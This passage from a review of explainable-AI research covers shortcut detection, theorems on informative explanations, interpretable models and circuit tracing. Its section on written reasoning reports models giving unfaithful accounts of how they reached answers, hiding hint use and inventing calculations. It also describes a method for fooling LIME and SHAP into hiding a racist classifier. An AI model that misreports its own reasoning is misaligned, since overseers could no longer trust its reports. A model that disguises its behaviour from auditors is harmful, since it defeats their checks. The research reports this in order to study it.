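Attributions and concept activation could reveal the shortcut when it was visible and the researchers knew what to look for. Both did worse with the blurred background. When the researchers examined only images without the shortcut, as someone unaware of it might, none of the methods could reliably tell models that used the shortcut from models that did not. Attributions also wrongly indicated a shortcut in some models that did not use it.

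Adebayo and colleagues also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for use. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, no type of explanation helped participants detect the faulty models. Even with a warning, only concept activation helped, and only when the shortcuts were visible.

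Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain more information than people can see. They trained a second program to judge from an explanation alone whether a model relied on a shortcut. On images of simple shapes with a small square as the shortcut, the program was right 80% of the time with heat maps and 89% with influential training examples, compared with 50% for guessing. But it had learned from the explanations of 70 faulty models that all used the same shortcut. Someone would have to know about a shortcut to train such a program, so the result does not help people find shortcuts they don't already suspect.

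These findings are compatible with DeGrave's success. His team had already seen the networks fail at new hospitals, knew that the positive and negative images came from different places, and was looking at films with visible letters. An engineer with one accurate network and a few clean images has none of those advantages.

A domain model therefore has to cover what should not matter as well as what should. For X-rays, the features that should not matter might include lettering, image sharpness, hospital and patient position. Researchers can test the data for these features before they train a model on it, but they would miss any shortcut they had not listed. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each built to detect one suspected shortcut. If such a network can separate infected from uninfected patients, the dataset contains that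 shortcut. The tests found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 dataset, and none in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled.

### What a perfect model would leave open

Oh and Jin argue that some questions would remain even if the model and its explanation were both perfect. They are concerned with scientists who train a network on some phenomenon, apply an explanation method, and conclude that the reported features show how the phenomenon itself works. Testing reliability means comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes, and testing faithfulness means comparing the explanation with the model. Neither involves examining what produces the outcomes in the world, so passing both tests cannot show that the model works the way the phenomenon does.

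They build the argument from the COVID-19 networks. Letters on the film were a shortcut that failed at new hospitals, so testing there could expose it. But if patients' position on the table matched the diagnosis at every hospital that anyone could test, a model that detected disease and a model that detected position would give identical predictions on all the available data, and testing could not distinguish them. Adding another hospital would help only if position did not match diagnosis there.

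An image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one could show whether the model relies on signs of disease or on position. The available data contain no such image, so researchers have to create one or look elsewhere. They could edit signs of disease into an image without changing the position, or find a ward that photographs every patient in the same position. Both require knowledge of disease or hospital practice that the model and its explanation do not provide.

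The gap remains even for a model that uses no shortcut and is right about every possible input. A pendulum clock and a quartz clock can show the same time using different mechanisms, and an accurate diagram of the quartz clock would teach nothing about pendulums. In the same way, two networks could compute identical outputs by different means, only one of which matches nature. A scientist with the matching network would believe something true about nature, but only by luck, because the same tests would have supported a false belief if the scientist had the other network.

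One possible reply is to build causal knowledge into the network from the start, so that it can represent only mechanisms of the right kind. Oh and Jin accept that this can work, but point out that the knowledge then comes from the network's designers, and that any details the design leaves open could still differ from nature. XPLAIN is the extreme case, since people had written down all the medical knowledge behind its advice.

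A faithful explanation of a reliable model can offer a hypothesis, but Oh and Jin think even that hypothesis needs support from elsewhere. The support might come from an independent theory, similar systems whose workings scientists already know, or experiments on the phenomenon itself. They leave open how much evidence is enough.

They also accept that a predictor's good record can justify believing its predictions without explaining the mechanism. A doctor who only wants to know whether a patient has COVID-19 could rely on a perfect predictor. Mechanisms matter more when people use a prediction to change what happens next. The doctors could foresee the danger to asthma patients only because they knew why those patients had survived.

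## Whether an explanation of a complex model tells the user anything about it

A doctor who checks a heat map against a textbook is relying on the heat map to describe the network. If a very different network could have produced the same map, the comparison is a weak test of the network. Günther and colleagues, whose paper has also appeared as *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study mathematically how much a person can rule out about a model from one prediction and its explanation.

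### What "informative" means

Suppose a bank gives an applicant a credit score and an explanation. She does not know the bank's model, but she may know what kind of model it is, such as a decision tree at most three questions deep. Call the set of all such models *F*. Two smaller sets matter:

- *F*-predict contains every model in *F* that gives her the same score as the bank's model.
- *F*-explain contains every model in *F* that gives her the same score and for which the same explanation would be valid.

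If the two sets are identical, the explanation is trivial. "Your score is 430 because the model's output was 430" is trivial even though it is perfectly faithful. A plausible story that someone made up without looking at the model is also trivial.

An explanation can rule out a few models and still be nearly worthless. Günther and colleagues therefore call it informative only if *F*-explain is strictly less complex than *F*-predict. They measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit random labels, a quantity known as Rademacher complexity. To calculate it, draw *n* random inputs, toss a coin for each one and label it +1 or −1. Then find the function in the set whose outputs best match the labels, and average the result over many draws and tosses:

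*R*ₙ = average of [ max over *f* of (1/*n*) Σ σᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ) ].

Here σᵢ is the label of input *x*ᵢ. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set of functions that can match every pattern of coin tosses scores 1, and a set with only one function scores 0 because its agreement with the tosses averages to zero.

If the explanation does not lower this number, the models that remain possible can fit random labels as well as before. The applicant has then learned nothing substantial about how the bank's model treats anyone else, or how it would treat her if her circumstances changed.

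### Two functions and their slopes

The simplest local explanation of a smooth function is its gradient, which for one feature is the slope at the input. Suppose a user knows that a model has the form *f*(*x*) = *wx* + *b*, and learns that *f*(2) = 7 and that the slope there is 3. Then *w* must be 3 and *b* must be 1, so the user knows the whole function.

Now consider

*f*(*x*) = *x* + 0.01 sin(1000*x*).

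This function stays within 0.01 of the line *x*, so its overall slope is 1. But its gradient is 1 + 10 cos(1000*x*), which is 11 at zero. A user who extended that slope from 0 to 1 would expect an output of 11, but the true output is about 1.01. At *x* = 0.00314 the gradient is about −9, so an almost identical input would get an explanation with the opposite sign.

Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function that stays within a fixed distance of some straight line, however small that distance. They prove the same for all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1, and for all polynomials in that range.

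The proof for differentiable functions starts with the function in *F*-predict that best fits the coin tosses. Its gradient at the applicant's input may differ from the reported one, but the random inputs almost certainly all lie some distance from hers. So one can change the function in a tiny region around her input to give it the reported gradient there, without changing its value at any of the random inputs. The changed function belongs to *F*-explain and fits the tosses just as well.

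Preventing this requires a limit, β, on how fast the gradient changes. Limiting the function's steepness alone is not enough, because a slope within that limit can still change sign over a tiny distance. With one feature and a limit of β, a straight line drawn from the input along the reported slope is wrong by at most β*d*²/2 at distance *d*. For the wiggly function β is 10,000, so at a distance of 0.01 the line could be wrong by as much as 0.5, fifty times the distance moved. If β were 2, the error would be at most 0.0001.

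### SHAP, rules and counterfactuals

SHAP takes in much more of a model's behaviour than a gradient does, but its scores are still uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. To score an applicant's features, the usual version of SHAP runs the model on invented applicants who share some of her values and take the rest from other people. Suppose the bank records income to the cent and hers is €31,412.07. Few real applicants, if any, share that exact figure, so a tree of unlimited depth can give the invented applicants whatever outputs produce the reported scores and still fit any labels for a random sample of real applicants.

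The result also holds for additive models whose curves are trees of unlimited depth. This is more surprising, because each SHAP score in an additive model is exactly the height of that feature's curve minus the curve's average height. But these curves can jump anywhere, so a user can't infer anything about the height at age 68 from the height at 67.

SHAP becomes informative when the model is a decision tree of limited depth. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average, so anyone who knows the prediction can work out the average. If fitting random labels takes all the leaves that a tree of that depth can have, the tree may be unable to also produce the right average. Trees consistent with the explanation then can't fit some patterns that were possible before it, so the complexity falls.

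The same thing happens with an "anchor", a rule with a stated precision, such as "the model refuses 95% of applicants with low income and no guarantor". A deep tree can put the 5% of exceptions anywhere, so it can still fit any labels for a random sample of these applicants. If the precision is 100%, there are no exceptions, so the anchor is informative even for trees of unlimited depth.

A counterfactual explanation usually gives one nearby input with a different output. Deep trees and continuous functions are flexible enough to fit one extra point whatever their outputs elsewhere, so that point is uninformative about the rest of the model. The nearest input with a different output is informative, because it guarantees that every closer input gets the same output as the original. Most software instead searches until it finds any input with a different output, which gives no guarantee about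 the inputs in between.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function whose gradient is limited and changes slowly |
| SHAP scores | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | a tree of any depth |
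| Some counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The title *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* is therefore too strong. Two kinds of explanation in the table are also informative for complex models, and both guarantee the output throughout a region of inputs. The minimal sufficient reasons that Izza and colleagues extracted from decision trees provide the same kind of guarantee. Finding such a region for a large network and proving that it has no exceptions is hard.

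### Reporting how far an explanation holds

A provider can also fix an uninformative explanation by stating how stable it is. For any function of limited steepness, a gradient becomes informative if the provider guarantees a limit on how much the gradient changes within a stated distance of the input.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year, save it, and reapply at 34. She assumes that the higher income will not count against her and that being two years older will not matter. With a complex model, either assumption could be false even though the bank's statement was true.

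An explanation card would let a user see which assumptions are safe. One sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account and save 100 marks. According to the card, the advice also holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Changes in housing or other loans would not affect the advice, but a new job or another dependant might. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with a region of stability is informative.

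They prove a similar theorem for SHAP scores that stay nearly constant among similar people, but even stable scores can mislead. In one heart-disease example, the score for age rose with age among a patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. Yet increasing the patient's own age lowered the predicted risk, because it also changed the scores of other features. A doctor looking only at the age scores would naturally expect the risk to rise. The card shows how much the prediction can change, so the doctor can see when the scores are no guide to that change.

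An explanation with one of these cards may still be useless because the guaranteed region is too small for anyone to act on, though the user would at least find that out. The sample loan card describes a decision tree, whose boundaries a provider can read off exactly. A provider cannot do this for a deep network and would have to prove the region by other means or estimate it from samples.

### How far the theorems reach

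The negative results depend on what the user already knows. According to these results, a gradient is useless to someone who knows only that the model is differentiable, because a differentiable function can still behave very strangely. Real networks may be much smoother, and Günther and colleagues themselves cite accurate image classifiers with low curvature. But a user cannot learn from the explanation that a network is smooth, so someone has to establish that separately.

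The SHAP theorems for trees also assume that features vary continuously. Many loan records contain yes-or-no entries, such as whether there is a guarantor, and real applicants often share those values. The argument about exact incomes therefore does not directly apply to such data.

Any reduction in complexity, however small, makes an explanation "informative" under this definition, even if a person could not use it. If a user knew only that β was at most 10,000, a gradient would be formally informative, but it would be a poor guide to the wiggly function more than about a thousandth of a unit from the point where it was taken. Günther and colleagues accept that an explanation must be informative to be useful, but that being informative is not enough. They leave open how to measure the amount of information.

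Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit on explanations of a whole model. They call an explanation completely faithful if someone could calculate the model's output probabilities from it to any precision. Up to small terms, they show that

length of the explanation + log perplexity ≥ average complexity of the right output given the input.

Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the correct output, and the complexity on the right-hand side is the length of the shortest program that turns the input into that output. The inequality holds because a completely faithful explanation of a good model, plus a short code for the model's remaining errors, would be a program for producing the correct output, so the two together cannot be shorter than the shortest such program.

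Suzuki and Wang conclude that when a good model produces complex outputs, a short explanation has to leave something out, and that people should explain only the parts that matter for the application. Their theorem limits explanations of models that produce essays or images, but it places almost no limit on explaining a loan model, because a very short program can print an output such as "refuse".

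### Scores that do not answer the user's question

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) combines a theorem with experiments on ordinary networks. The experiments matter because a worst-case theorem might apply only to contrived models. The paper covers attribution methods that share two properties with SHAP: the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and if the features do not interact, each feature gets the score it would get alone.

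With a single feature, such a score is just the prediction minus the average. If income is the only feature and an applicant's score is +0.2, her predicted chance of approval is 20 percentage points above average. She cannot tell from the score whether earning more would raise or lower her chance.

The theorem extends this to many features. Suppose a user guesses from the score whether the output rises or falls as income increases. Let *a* be the guaranteed chance of being right when the output rises, and *b* the guaranteed chance when it falls. For any class of models that includes certain simple bent lines, *a* + *b* is at most 1, the same total a coin toss gives. To prove this, Bilodeau and colleagues fix the model's behaviour near the applicant however they like, then adjust its behaviour far away so that the average, and with it the score, equals any number they choose.

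The experiments tested SHAP and a related method, Integrated Gradients, on ten networks trained on each of eight standard datasets. Both methods were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing, but the test was harsh because it treated single pixels as features, and people don't read heat maps one pixel at a time.

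Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. If an applicant wants to know whether a guarantor would help, the bank can change that entry and run the model again. DeGrave and colleagues did much the same when they swapped the letters on X-rays. Each extra run shows exactly how one change affects the output, so testing many possible changes takes many runs.

Amoukou and Brunel (2025) argue in *Regional Explanations* that SHAP-style scores and LIME cannot reliably identify the features that matter near an input, even when both are calculated exactly and the features are unrelated to each other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in Lean, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. If income and tax paid carry almost the same information, one good model may rely on income and an equally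 good one on tax, so a faithful ranking has to differ between them. A ranking is therefore poor evidence about the world, though it can still be right about one particular model.

### Models built to look fair

The freedom that these proofs exploit is also available to a dishonest company. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, started with a deliberately racist classifier for ProPublica's COMPAS data. It predicted high risk for every Black defendant and low risk for everyone else. They then hid it in three steps:

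1. They altered real records in the way that LIME or SHAP does.
2. They trained a random forest to tell the altered records from the real ones.
3. They built a combined model that used race for records that looked real, and a harmless decoy feature for records that looked altered.

Real defendants got the racist prediction, while the explanation methods mostly saw the decoy. In one case LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the change and 0 after it. Slack and colleagues repeated the attack on two other datasets and counted how often the decoy replaced the sensitive feature as the most important one:

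| Data and sensitive feature | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 100% | 84% |
| Crime rates in US communities, race | 100% | 100% |
| German credit, gender | 91% | 85% |

The models built to fool LIME made the same predictions as the original classifiers on every test record. Those built to fool SHAP agreed with the originals on between 75% and 91% of records.

An auditor could have immediately detected the COMPAS classifier's racial bias without any explanation, by comparing its outputs for real Black and white defendants. The attack is a reason to distrust an explanation from a company that wants to pass an audit. The theorems apply more broadly, including when a developer is honestly trying to debug a model.

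### Looking inside the network

LIME and SHAP use only a model's inputs and outputs. Someone with the model's weights can also study the calculation itself, as mechanistic interpretability aims to do. Its explanations usually describe circuits, which are sets of internal parts that together produce some behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that behaviour arises from how these parts interact, so a list of what they represent is not enough.

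In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single unit in the model often takes part in many unrelated tasks, so they first trained a replacement for parts of the model. The replacement has 30 million units, and many of them each respond to a single recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given text, they drew a graph of which concepts activated which others, removed the weak links and grouped similar concepts.

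For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, the concept of Dallas activates Texas, and Texas and "capital" together activate Austin. The replacement is an imperfect copy, so Rudin's objection to such copies applies, and Lindsey and colleagues treat the graph as a hypothesis. They tested it on the original network by suppressing the Texas concept and activating California in its place, and the output changed to "Sacramento".

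They also gave the model a medical case, a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. The graph contained concepts for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the text never mentioned it. When they suppressed those concepts, the most likely answer became decreased appetite, which would point to a gallbladder or bile duct problem instead. A doctor can check these intermediate steps against medical knowledge. In another case, about possible heart failure, the graph did not show whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against another.

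### How a language model adds 36 and 59

The clearest example of a convincing but unfaithful explanation comes from the same paper. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gives 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. The circuit has two paths that run in parallel:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. It treats the problem as roughly 36 plus roughly 60 and concludes that the sum is near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. It has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

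The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the circuit again for this longer conversation and found the same two paths.

Anyone who knows arithmetic can confirm that 95 is right and that the schoolbook method is valid. The answer and the explanation both pass a check against domain knowledge, but the explanation is wrong about how the model got the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add separately.

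The written method gives good reason to believe that 36 + 59 = 95, so on Fok and Weld's view the explanation is adequate. It is less useful for predicting where the model will fail. Someone who believed the model used this method might look for mistakes in carrying, but a failure in the estimating path could instead produce 85 or 105, which have the right last digit but are off by ten.

The circuit also gives information about more than a single sum, which a gradient may not. The part that handles numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active when the model completed an academic citation. The publication year was 1995, the sum of the journal's volume number (36) and the year before its founding (1959). Replacing that part with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the model's answer to 1998.

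### Written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is sometimes close to a record of how the model reached the answer, but users can easily take it for one when it isn't. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its internal activity included the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of that calculation. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

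Larger studies have to rely on tests that take less work. In a common one, researchers add a hint to a question, check whether it changes the model's answer, and then look for any mention of it in the written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) collects results from several groups. In one study, reasoning models that used a hint said so in only 1% to 20% of cases. Another study tested 12 models with downloadable weights and found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, which depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size.

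Training can make the problem worse. One group found that rewarding a model only for correct answers lowered the faithfulness of its reasoning by 10 to 14 percentage points without reducing its accuracy. This is unsurprising, since such a reward doesn't depend on whether the model describes its own computation accurately.

The percentages are hard to compare because the tests measure different things. Some tests check whether the written reasoning leaves out a hint that influenced the model's answer. Others corrupt a written step and check whether the answer changes, which shows whether the model depends on that step. One study of the second kind found that steps stopped having any influence after 70% to 85% of the text. A model could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. None of the percentages measures whether written reasoning helps a reader spot wrong answers.

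### How much of a network these accounts cover

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the texts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. Their replacement model also leaves out the attention layers, which move information between words, and copies their behaviour from the original. According to Anthropic, a person needed a few hours to understand the circuit for a text of only tens of words, so a bank could hardly do this for every applicant.

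One response is to train networks that are easier to analyze. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a language model with most of its weights forced to zero. On a set of simple tasks, its circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well. Deleting the few units in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient. Training a sparse network is close to Rudin's advice to build a readable model, although nobody could work through the whole network by hand. The researchers also trained "bridges" that translate between a sparse network and an existing ordinary one.

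Results from 2026 are more detailed but come mostly from small models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) examines one that completes simple stories. Given the opening "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it predicts "eat" with 98% probability. For 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 units reproduced at least 95% of the model's behaviour, and the median circuit had 12 units. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights in sparse networks can be understood individually, unlike in ordinary networks.

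AI may also reduce the work of explaining circuits. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents 84 partly artificial circuits that researchers had already located. The agents proposed what each part did, tested their proposals by intervening on the circuit, and revised them. They produced useful explanations, though none of the four language models tested was consistently the best. The method also worked on an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary network with about eight billion weights.

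A circuit that reproduces a behaviour may not be the only one that does. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes a shift among researchers from looking for the smallest circuit behind a behaviour to describing families of circuits that work. An auditor who finds a harmless circuit behind a loan refusal therefore cannot rule out that another part of the network would have produced the same refusal for a worse reason.

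## Whether simple models lose accuracy, and whether people understand them

A bank that cannot get a trustworthy explanation of a network could use a simple model instead. Rudin thinks this usually loses little or no accuracy on data with meaningful features. If she is right, the bank has little reason to use the network. But its staff also need to make good use of a model they can read, and experiments on whether people do so have had surprising results.

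### Why a good simple model may exist

Rudin's optimism rests on the Rashomon set of nearly equally accurate models. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a Kurosawa film in which four people give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set for a class of models *F* and a tolerance θ:

Rashomon set = all *f* in *F* with error(*f*) ≤ lowest error in *F* + θ.

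If the best model misclassifies 20% of the training cases and θ is 0.05, every model that misclassifies at most 25% of them belongs to the set.

They argue that a large set of good models is likely to contain a simple one. The easiest version of the argument assumes that simple models are scattered at random through the whole class of models. Suppose the class has 100,000 models, of which 1% are good and 526 are simple. The chance that none of the simple models is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or half a percent. Keeping the chance that low would require 5,156 simple models if only 0.1% of the class were good, or 104 if 5% were good.

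Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample, and good models are also far rarer in practice. When they estimated the share of good models among decision trees seven questions deep, even the "large" shares were only around 10⁻³⁷ percent. At that rate, a random sample would need more than 10³⁹ simple models to be likely to include a good one, but a table with 20 yes-or-no features allows only about 300 billion trees that are three questions deep.

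The argument therefore also needs the premise that for every good complex model there is a simple one with nearly the same outputs. Semenova and colleagues prove that a large enough Rashomon set must contain several simple models if this premise holds and small changes in a model cause only small changes in its error. They admit that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

Semenova and colleagues ran five standard methods, from logistic regression to large collections of trees, on 38 public datasets. Whenever the Rashomon set was large, all five methods performed within about five percentage points of one another. They sometimes also tied when the measured set was small. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods first and, if they tie, searching for a simple model. This seems sensible, but five points is a loose standard for a tie, because a gap that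 size would mean 50 extra errors among 1,000 loan applicants.

### Why noise favours simple models

In many of the cases Rudin cares about, the outcome depends partly on chance, which statisticians call noise. Whether police arrest a released prisoner again may depend on whether he finds a job, which no record could have shown on the day of his release.

Noise narrows the accuracy gap between good and mediocre models. Suppose one model would be right 95% of the time and another 90%, but chance then reverses 30% of the outcomes. The first model is now right 68% of the time and the second 66%, so the gap shrinks from five points to two.

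Noise also makes complex models harder to train, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training data that do not recur in new cases. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, added noise to four real datasets and trained decision trees on them. As the noise increased, the trees' performance on new cases fell further below their performance on the training cases, and a standard procedure for choosing a tree's depth picked shallower trees. They cite estimates that 8% to 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are wrong.

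Simple models tend to lose the least accuracy where no model predicts very well. A three-rule list can predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, partly because chance limits how accurate either can be. A court that chooses the list loses no accuracy, but the predictions it gets are still poor.

The argument fails when there is no noise and the pattern is complicated. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that the Rashomon set can then be extremely small. One example is predicting whether a row of 20 tossed coins shows an even number of heads. A decision tree that omits even one coin is right only half the time, and one that uses all 20 needs more than a million leaves. Yet a person can do the task by counting the heads, so whether a simple model exists can depend on which operations the model may use. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*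 (2025) limits its claim that there is no trade-off to cases with enough noise and a simple class of models that can approximate the complex one.

### How large the gap is on tables of data

For data in tables, the usual complex alternative to a simple model is a set of boosted trees. A training program fits one small tree, then a second to the remaining errors, and so on, often for hundreds of trees. The model's output is the sum of the trees' outputs. LightGBM and XGBoost are two popular programs for training boosted trees.

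*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares them with four more readable methods. One is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model like the one that Caruana and colleagues fitted to pneumonia patients. Another, RuleFit, extracts rules from trees and gives each a weight. The last two, IAIML-R and IAIML-A, are the paper's own and add up weighted patterns of one or two conditions, along with some single features. These are the averages on 24 real datasets, which cover subjects such as credit, marketing and health:

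| Method | AUC | Parts in the model |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.909 | 3,051 |
| EBM | 0.908 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | 0.908 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | 0.900 | 133 |
| IAIML-R | 0.900 | 140 |
| IAIML-A | 0.898 | 134 |

A part is a leaf in boosted trees, an entry in a lookup table in the EBM, and a single rule or term in the other models. Out of 1,000 pairs, each with one borrower who defaults and one who repays, LightGBM would rank about 909 correctly, the EBM 908 and RuleFit 900.

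An average can hide a large loss on one problem. The paper also tested the methods on 16 artificial datasets, one of which used a pattern from modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of hours on a clock. IAIML-R scored 0.997 on that dataset, but IAIML-A scored only 0.710 because its building blocks could not express the pattern. On three small medical datasets, with 155 to 768 patients, the better of the two IAIML methods beat all the other methods by 0.005 to 0.01 AUC, though picking the better method after seeing the scores slightly inflates that lead.

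These results support Rudin, but the models are much larger than a three-rule list. Even 133 weighted rules are far more than anyone can keep in mind.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares readable methods, including smaller models such as sparse trees, with one another on 216 real datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM was slightly ahead and a crude method called naive Bayes was behind. The scores of the rest, including sparse trees and logistic regression, overlapped too much to rank reliably. For predicting numbers, the EBM was clearly first and decision trees were in the lowest of three groups. A small tree may therefore be a better choice for deciding whether to grant a loan than for estimating the price of a house. Methods that search for very small models also took significantly longer to train.

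Other comparisons had similar results. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 classification tasks from drug research, in which opaque collections of models were more accurate than decision trees and rule lists, but only by a limited amount. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) presents an additive model that uses a separate small neural network for each feature and each chosen pair of features. An actuary can plot what each small network does, so nobody has to understand the weights. In most of the paper's tests, the model predicted better than both traditional insurance models and black boxes.

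Boosted trees may no longer be the most accurate complex models, however. A tabular foundation model is a large network trained in advance on many tables. Given past cases from a new table, it predicts new cases without further training. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that one such model outperformed boosted trees on private datasets with up to 50,000 rows and 500 features. An EBM that matches boosted trees could therefore be less accurate than the best complex model. A bank that now uses boosted trees could still switch to the EBM with little or no loss of accuracy.

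### Images, speech and open-ended text

Each column in a loan table means something by itself, but the brightness of one pixel in a photograph of a face means almost nothing, and moving the camera slightly changes which pixels show the face. Speech is similar, because a recording consists of thousands of air-pressure readings per second. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) states that even large collections of decision trees cannot outperform neural networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features, because each question in a tree uses only one feature.

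No simple model performs nearly as well as neural networks on these tasks, or at writing open-ended text. For text, Suzuki and Wang's limit on short explanations also applies.

For images, Rudin's side offers prototype networks, such as the bird identifier she uses as an example. Researchers have since built similar networks for tables. *XNNTab* (2025) describes one called ProtoGate, which learns typical examples of each class and classifies a new case by its similarity to them. A person can compare the new row with a typical example column by column. With photographs, the user can see which parts the network matched, which is an improvement on a heat map, but has to trust that those parts are similar.

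### Pricing apartments with a model in view

Even when a simple model is accurate enough, it may not help the people who use it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants used a model to help them estimate what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for.

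One version of the model used only two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The other version used six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its output. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

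In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. A comparison group priced the apartments without a model.

People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's output most accurately. Their advantage was about 12 times its standard error, much too large to be due to chance. They were also slightly more confident in the model than people who had the eight-feature version with its formula hidden.

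But they did not follow its advice more closely. On the ten ordinary apartments, the two groups' estimates differed from the model's predictions by similar amounts, and the gap between the groups was only 0.67 standard errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had sized the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference. Following the model more closely would have helped, because people using it were less accurate than the model alone. They were more accurate than people without a model, but there was no complementary performance.

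The last two apartments were a test of whether participants could catch a large mistake by the model. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms and had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model valued it at $1,190,000. Participants with a model overestimated the apartment's price more than participants without one. Seeing the formula made no significant difference to how far their estimates were from the model's.

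The other apartment was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula priced it at $1,516,000, of which $700,000 came from the second and third bathrooms. Anyone who could see the formula could have worked this out, but people who saw a formula corrected the price less than people who did not (*p* = 0.003).

### Why the formula got in the way

The other three experiments looked for the reason. This table shows how seeing the formula affected people's ability to correct the model on the unusual apartments:

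| Experiment | People | What changed | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Worse on one of two apartments |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Worse on one of two |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates first | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | No guess of the model's output | Worse on both |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the odd combination of rooms | No significant difference |

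Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the strange number of bathrooms. The fourth experiment fits this explanation, because a one-line warning improved everyone's estimates and removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. In the first two experiments, people who had just predicted the model's high price may also have stuck too closely to that figure. In those experiments, the group that saw the most information, the full eight-feature formula, did worst at guessing the model's output and estimating prices.

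Another danger is that people who have learned a model's rule can no longer check it independently. In a pilot for the third experiment, people saw the two-feature formula at work on earlier apartments, then estimated the price of each new one before seeing the model's prediction. Their estimates were closer to the model's predictions than other people's were, probably because they had learned to price bathrooms as the model did.

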